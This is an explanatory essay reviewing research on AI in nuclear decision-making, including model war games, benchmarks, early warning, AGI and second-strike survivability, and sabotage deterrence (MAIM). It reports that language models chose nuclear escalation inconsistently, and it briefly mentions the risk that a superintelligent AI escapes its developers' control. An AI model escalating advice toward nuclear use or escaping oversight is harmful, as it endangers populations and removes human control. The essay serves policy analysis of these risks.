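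Payne's most relevant result is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. He can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. Still, a model that seemed restrained in tests without a deadline might give very different advice during a missile warning, which always comes with one.

A larger test had milder results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers and a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%.

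The two studies conflict less than they appear to from these numbers. Payne counted games with any nuclear use, and his games averaged about 31 choices each. If players used nuclear weapons at random in 2% of their choices, nearly half of such games would include nuclear use. A real gap remains, which could come from the rules, the choice of models or the back-and-forth of a long game.

Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who saw one answer might take it for a considered recommendation, unaware that the same software would have given a milder answer if asked again. Consistency wouldn't make the advice safe, since Gemini, the most consistent model in these scenarios, also chose nuclear use most often.

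Comparisons between AI models and people have given mixed results on which is more aggressive. Jensen and colleagues describe an earlier US-China game in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. But in *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a simulation by NSI, a group at George Mason University, a committee of people and a committee played by GPT-4 handled the same crisis over a disabled American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. The people kept trying to escalate, while NSI found that the AI played defensively.

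Panda and Reddie argue that games between models are evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. The games also can't show how a real command system would perform, since officers would question the advice and the military would have configured the software for the job. They do show how much a model's answer can vary with the deadline, the wording or chance, which anyone planning to give a commander such a model would need to know.

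### When both sides use AI

Keating's last mechanism could cause escalation even if neither side's AI makes an obvious mistake. He imagines a confrontation between the United States and China in which each side's AI interprets the other's moves and recommends responses, until a conventional fight turns nuclear faster than the commanders intended. He likens this to a crash in 2010, when fast trading algorithms reacting to one another knocked 9% off the Dow Jones stock index within minutes. Prices recovered almost as quickly, and human traders only later understood what had happened. The comparison comes from *Army of None*, a book by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre.

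The comparison with trading algorithms best fits the conventional part of such a war. A person has to approve a nuclear launch, unlike an algorithmic trade, and that slows the process. By then, however, the systems might already have created a situation in which launching seemed necessary. Payne's games offer a little support, since the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level move. But each turn waited until both players had chosen their actions, so the games didn't test the effects of speed.

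The protection depends largely on whether commanders would insist on approving each step. Keating played a Chinese general in a war game about Taiwan run by the Hoover Institution, a Stanford think tank. His group had to decide whether to switch on an AI targeting system, and then whether to let it fire on American ships without human approval. They switched it on, but almost everyone who played wanted to keep a human in the loop, which Keating found reassuring.

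The game is weak evidence about nuclear weapons, because its system was for conventional targeting. More worryingly, in many of the nuclear games run by Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's war-gaming program, players worried about losing command and control asked for algorithms that would decide on a nuclear counterstrike by themselves, according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. Perhaps people prefer human control as long as they expect humans to be able to exercise it.

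### The case for AI in early warning

The base-rate example suggests that AI could do the most good by cutting false alarms. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses speed, shape and altitude to assess whether an object is likely to be a missile. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or detect unusual readings that point to a faulty sensor. Agahi notes that technical failures have caused several false alarms.

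If engineers set a filter like this to dismiss more doubtful signals, it may also dismiss a real missile. A country whose submarines could retaliate after an attack can accept that risk more easily than one that relies on launching before the warheads land.

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that faster analysis with AI could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate, although false positives could increase the danger. Shanahan accepts that AI might improve early warning and the tracking of an adversary's forces, but on balance he expects the risks to outweigh the benefits if AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces human involvement in launches. These views are compatible, because saving five minutes in analysis helps only if the president can use them to deliberate and the military doesn't just expect an answer sooner.

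Shanahan also worries about errors that spread from one AI system to another. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, such as language models, in assessments that support nuclear options. A president would then at least know which sources might share the same mistake.

For now, the Pentagon seems in no great hurry to use AI in nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that these are "taking a back seat" to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis, although some work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of NC3.

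Defense is harder to separate from retaliation than the word "warning" suggests. Keating says the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was reportedly partly about whether Anthropic would let the military use its systems while commanders planned a response to incoming missiles. Keating warns that this kind of planning can itself lead to escalation, even though using AI to shoot down missiles might sound like an easy case.

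AI Frontiers argues that the debate pays too much attention to AI launching weapons. It says political leaders are too confident in their own judgment to hand over the decision, and militaries have little need for AI to strike large targets that they have usually chosen in advance. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests by the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The more likely dangers, in its view, are arms racing, miscalculation and shorter decision times.

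This is a good argument against the movie scenario in which AI seizes control, and Keating largely agrees with it. He finished his reporting less worried about that and more worried about people using nuclear weapons with AI's help. The article is weaker on advice. It says no leader would blindly follow an AI against their own judgment, but Keating worries that AI will already have shaped that judgment.

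### A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan want governments to stop treating the human in the loop as a guarantee. They propose limiting the probability of an accidental launch, for example to less than one in 10 million per year, whatever mix of people and software a country uses. They base this on nuclear power regulation. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation, which engineers could meet in different ways.

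To estimate the risk, analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram of the ways one failure can lead to another. It might begin with an AI system reporting missiles that don't exist. Other systems may correct the error. If they don't, operators may catch it by checking the original sensor data. If they miss it, the false warning moves up the chain and becomes the basis for a recommendation to strike. Analysts would multiply the probabilities along each path, then add the results for the paths that end in a launch to get the total risk.

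Invented numbers can illustrate how much the human step matters. Suppose the AI falsely reports an attack once every ten years, other systems miss the error one time in 1,000, operators miss it one time in 100, and a president acts on the resulting advice one time in ten. The risk is then one in 10 million per year, exactly at the ceiling. If automation bias made operators miss one error in ten, the risk would be ten times higher, even with the same number of humans in the loop.

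Real figures are hard to find. Saltini and Pan concede that these methods are weak at capturing human and organizational failures, which are central here. An enemy could also hack several safeguards so that they fail at once, and multiplying their separate failure rates would then badly understate the danger. With only about 80 years of nuclear history, no country could confirm a one-in-10-million risk from experience either.

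Saltini and Pan think the attempt would be worthwhile even if it failed, because it would reveal how little a promise of human control guarantees. Commanders could begin part of it now by inserting false AI warnings into exercises and counting how often operators catch them. The results would be imperfect evidence, since people behave differently in a real crisis, but better than a study of cadets identifying aircraft.

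## Would advanced AI undo nuclear deterrence?

AI could upset deterrence by helping one country destroy another's nuclear weapons before anyone could fire them, even if it never advised a president. Goldstein and Salib consider this possibility because people often describe the race between the United States and China to build AGI as a contest whose winner will "rule the world". They argue that if AGI leaves countries able to launch a second strike, the winner won't rule the world, because other nuclear powers could still destroy the winning country. They also argue that if AGI lets its owner disarm those powers, the danger is grave whoever wins, because countries that see this coming will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

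Goldstein and Salib accept that AGI would transform conventional war. A country that had it could put the equivalent of millions of brilliant engineers to work on missiles, drones and cyberattacks, and might want to attack before its rivals caught up. But even an overwhelming conventional advantage wouldn't protect its cities from a nuclear-armed submarine that survived the attack.

### Could AGI disarm a nuclear power?

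Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligence could probably undo nuclear deterrence. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that better sensors would locate even the quietest submarines, that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage nuclear forces from behind enemy lines, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow this.

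His historical examples are weaker than his predictions. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which better technology destroyed a huge Iraqi army in 100 hours, but an army can win a conventional war while missing much of the enemy's force. He also cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders reportedly intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles. At that rate, 15 out of 1,500 nuclear warheads would get through.

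Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether Aschenbrenner is right, for several reasons. Nuclear weapons are 1940s technology, and the missiles that carry them can work with 1950s electronics. The weapons aren't networked, so nobody can hack them directly. The United States spreads them among silos, bombers and submarines and guards their locations closely. AGI may improve sensors dramatically, but physics limits how much information about a submarine's engine noise can travel through churning seawater.

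The argument about hacking is stronger for the weapons than for the chain of command. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that an attacker might instead hack the systems that transmit launch orders, which would leave the missiles intact but useless.

They are more worried about what governments would do to prevent this. If drones could assassinate a president, the United States might give more people the authority to launch. More countries might build dead hands. A weak state might hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate it all at once, causing a nuclear winter. Missile defenses couldn't stop this, because the weapons would be detonated where they were stored. (This last threat may be emptier than they suggest, because most models of nuclear winter depend on soot from burning cities.) All these measures would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch.

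Intact nuclear arsenals also wouldn't prevent every kind of domination. Nuclear threats are credible only when a country would risk its own destruction over the issue, and Goldstein and Salib note that the United States couldn't credibly make one over Ukraine. A country with AGI could therefore win proxy wars, in which nuclear powers back opposing sides without fighting each other directly. If the United States lost the AGI race, it could still defend its territory but probably couldn't stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

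Goldstein and Salib may be too optimistic in thinking there might be many more wars of this kind without much more risk of all-out nuclear war. Horowitz (2026) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that countries afraid of losing a conventional war at machine speed may adopt riskier nuclear policies, such as launching on warning or letting lower-ranking officers fire. A nuclear power that watched AGI defeat its allies in a few days could well have that fear.

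### Ten submarines

A hypothetical example shows why a nearly perfect attack isn't good enough. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one survives. If the attacker's chance of destroying each submarine rises to 99%, there is still about a 10% chance that at least one survives. Reducing that to 1% would require a 99.9% chance of destroying each one.

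These results depend heavily on each submarine's survival being independent of the others'. Suppose instead that the attacker has a new sensor with a 90% chance of revealing all ten submarines and a 10% chance of revealing none. The attacker still has a 90% chance of destroying any given submarine, but the chance that at least one survives is now 10% instead of 65%, the same as if there were only one submarine. A cyberattack that kept launch orders from reaching any of the submarines would have the same effect.

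A single breakthrough can also fail completely. If the defender found a way to fool the sensor, all ten submarines would survive and could retaliate. The possibility of such a breakthrough is also a good reason to keep weapons in silos and on bombers or trucks, since a sensor that finds submarines wouldn't help an attacker destroy those.

Crisis stability could suffer well before anyone had such a sensor. It would suffer if leaders came to believe that their chance of having a submarine survive had fallen from 65% to 10%, even if the true chance hadn't changed.

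### Why deterrence may survive

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think deterrence will probably hold. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026, they discussed three ways to defeat a second strike: destroying all the weapons, disabling the command network and intercepting the missiles.

Submarines are the hardest targets because seawater blocks nearly all radar and they are quiet compared with the surrounding ocean. They sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of wakes. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. Each submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so Winter-Levy thinks missing even one submarine would probably prevent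 the attacker from winning in any meaningful sense.

AI looks more promising against the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, since satellites already collect more images than analysts can examine. But the defender can hide roads under netting, build decoys or drive faster. Horowitz adds that finding a truck isn't enough, because it may have moved by the time a weapon arrives.

Winter-Levy says a missile defense system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's, could cost the United States $3.5 trillion over 20 years. He is least certain about cyberattacks on command networks. An attacker couldn't rehearse one on the real network, since the test might look like the start of a war. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a letter of instructions from the prime minister, to open if the country has been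 destroyed.

These are strong arguments against a perfect disarming strike, but a government might settle for less. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute among nuclear strategists over whether a partial strike would be worthwhile. Many academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's weapons would be pointless, because the other 10% would still devastate the United States. American policy has long favored "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. AI that found most of an enemy's weapons would matter much more to a president who favored damage limitation than to one who agreed with the academics.

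Winter-Levy expects dangerous periods if AI improves faster than defenders can adapt. The Cold War offers a partial precedent, since the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of it, though never good enough for a disarming strike. If the United States used AI to analyze intelligence it already collected, a rival might not learn of a breakthrough, and couldn't easily rule one out if none had happened.

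### Could cheap weapons tip the balance?

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, is more pessimistic. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he argues that disarming strikes have been impractical because of cost rather than physics. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to neutralize it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the advantage would shift to the defender.

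Pimpale predicts that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s, but his own example relies on a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would bring the interceptor's cost down to $1 million, the same as the missile's, so a defense that had to fire several interceptors at each missile would still cost more than the attack.

Even a tenfold reduction looks hard to reach with Pimpale's figures. At two rocket companies he examines, research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales take 21% to 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still have 31% to 51% of their costs, a two- or threefold reduction. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting those remaining production costs by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale's partial answer is that much of the price of components also pays for engineering.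 A satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

His plan for finding submarines relies on large fleets of satellites. Some would use radar to detect wakes, which works only in certain conditions, and others would use lasers to detect submarines within 200 meters of the surface, but only in clear weather. Neither type could follow a submarine continuously, so underwater drones would have to do that. In the example above, the attacker would need to locate all ten submarines at the same moment.

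In a longer report, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a country with a big enough lead in AI would need two to five years to become capable of a disarming strike. A rival would probably notice, since tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit are hard to hide. Pimpale replies that each new silo might cost the rival more than it costs the leader to defeat it. That would be a serious problem for silos, but much less of one for netting and decoys.

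Pimpale shows how deterrence could fail in the 2030s, but not that it probably will. He is more convincing about what happens before then. He writes that governments expecting to become vulnerable have reasons to expand their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning and target one another's satellites and chip industries. This argument supports the second half of Goldstein and Salib's dilemma, and it holds even if a disarming strike never becomes possible.

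### Confidence and automated threats

Horowitz makes the related argument that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. He suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted to automate than the United States. The Soviet decision to build Perimeter fits this pattern.

Russia fits this pattern less well, because it has a large and varied arsenal yet has shown more interest than the United States in unmanned nuclear weapons. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's weaker conventional forces. That is plausible, but it means that confidence in a second strike isn't enough to predict what a state will do. He also says there is too little evidence so far to test such claims.

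Besides fear, one motive for automation is to make nuclear threats more believable, which Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue in *Out of the Loop* that it could do. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small country is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal and the leader could always back down. A leader who had handed the launch to a computer might be unable to back down.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz describe an experiment with more than 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens nuclear use if NATO intervenes. Some participants read that people controlled the Russian weapons, and others that a computer would launch them automatically if it detected an intervention. They report that automation made the public 13 percentage points more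 likely to believe Russia would carry out its threat, and MPs nine points more likely to support backing down.

The evidence is suggestive but thin. In a sample of that size, divided into groups, nine points is only a handful of MPs. The automated threat was supposed to work by being more believable, but on average the MPs didn't find it so. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the threat made them less certain about the risk. The scenario also told participants that the system existed, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemies without showing them the code, and would have an incentive to bluff.

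Keating discusses the same idea in the Lawfare interview by Anderson and colleagues. He compares it to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window. In his version of the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy tells the Soviets that American ships will automatically fire on anyone who breaches the blockade, and that he can't prevent it. Keating doubts that an adversary would trust such a claim. He also thinks people see automation itself as escalation, and a frightened adversary might escalate rather than back down.

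Keating asked a former STRATCOM commander how he would react if North Korea handed its launch decisions to AI. The commander didn't expect this to happen, but said that if it did, he would recommend a much more aggressive American nuclear posture, including in how the United States targeted North Korea. This is one retired officer's answer to a hypothetical question, but it is consistent with another result from Schwartz and Horowitz, who found that automated threats made the British public more supportive of military spending than vague threats did.

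So a country that makes an automated threat might win one confrontation and still end up worse off. North Korea would be in particular danger. Its fear of a first strike made automation attractive, and a more aggressive American posture would increase that fear.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks doubts that governments would wait to see whether their second-strike forces survived superintelligence. In the interview by Frazier and colleagues, he says superintelligence could destabilize the nuclear balance by making submarines detectable or producing a missile defense that works. Its developers might also lose control of it. Other states would see both outcomes as threats to their survival, so he expects them to deter rivals from building it by threatening to sabotage their projects. He calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the usual name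 for nuclear deterrence between the Cold War superpowers.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe the threat as a series of escalating steps. A government would start by spying on a rival's project. It might then secretly corrupt the AI's training, openly attack the data center or its power supply with malware, and finally bomb the data center. They think bombing would probably be unnecessary because the earlier steps are relatively easy.

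Like MAD, MAIM depends on both sides remaining vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses, partly to preserve that vulnerability, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want similar agreements not to fortify data centers. They also propose building the centers far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. Hendrycks argues against making American AI companies completely spy-proof, because he thinks some openness between rivals is stabilizing.

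The two kinds of deterrence differ most in their timing. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, while sabotage has to come before superintelligence exists, when a government can only guess how close its rival is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this uncertainty its main objection to MAIM. Satellites can photograph data centers, and spies can count chips, but progress may come from a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model trained with far less computing power than they had expected it to need.

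A government could therefore miss a real breakthrough, or attack a data center that was running only ordinary cloud services. Because each side would know that the other might attack by mistake, both would have a reason to attack first. More spying might reduce the errors, but the same spies could steal the technology and speed up the race. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI inspectors could one day check a project without revealing its secrets. An AI Frontiers article replies that these tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late.

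Nuclear weapons also limit how far a government can escalate to stop a rival's AI project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the threat to stop them would depend on missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A country that bombed a data center in the United States or China would be attacking a nuclear power, which is a very good reason not to do it as long as both countries could still retaliate after a nuclear first strike.

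Reliable second strikes would also weaken one of the motives for sabotage, since a government confident in its submarines has less to fear from a rival's superintelligence. They wouldn't remove the other motive Hendrycks describes, the fear that an AI will escape its developers' control, because submarines can't deter such an AI.
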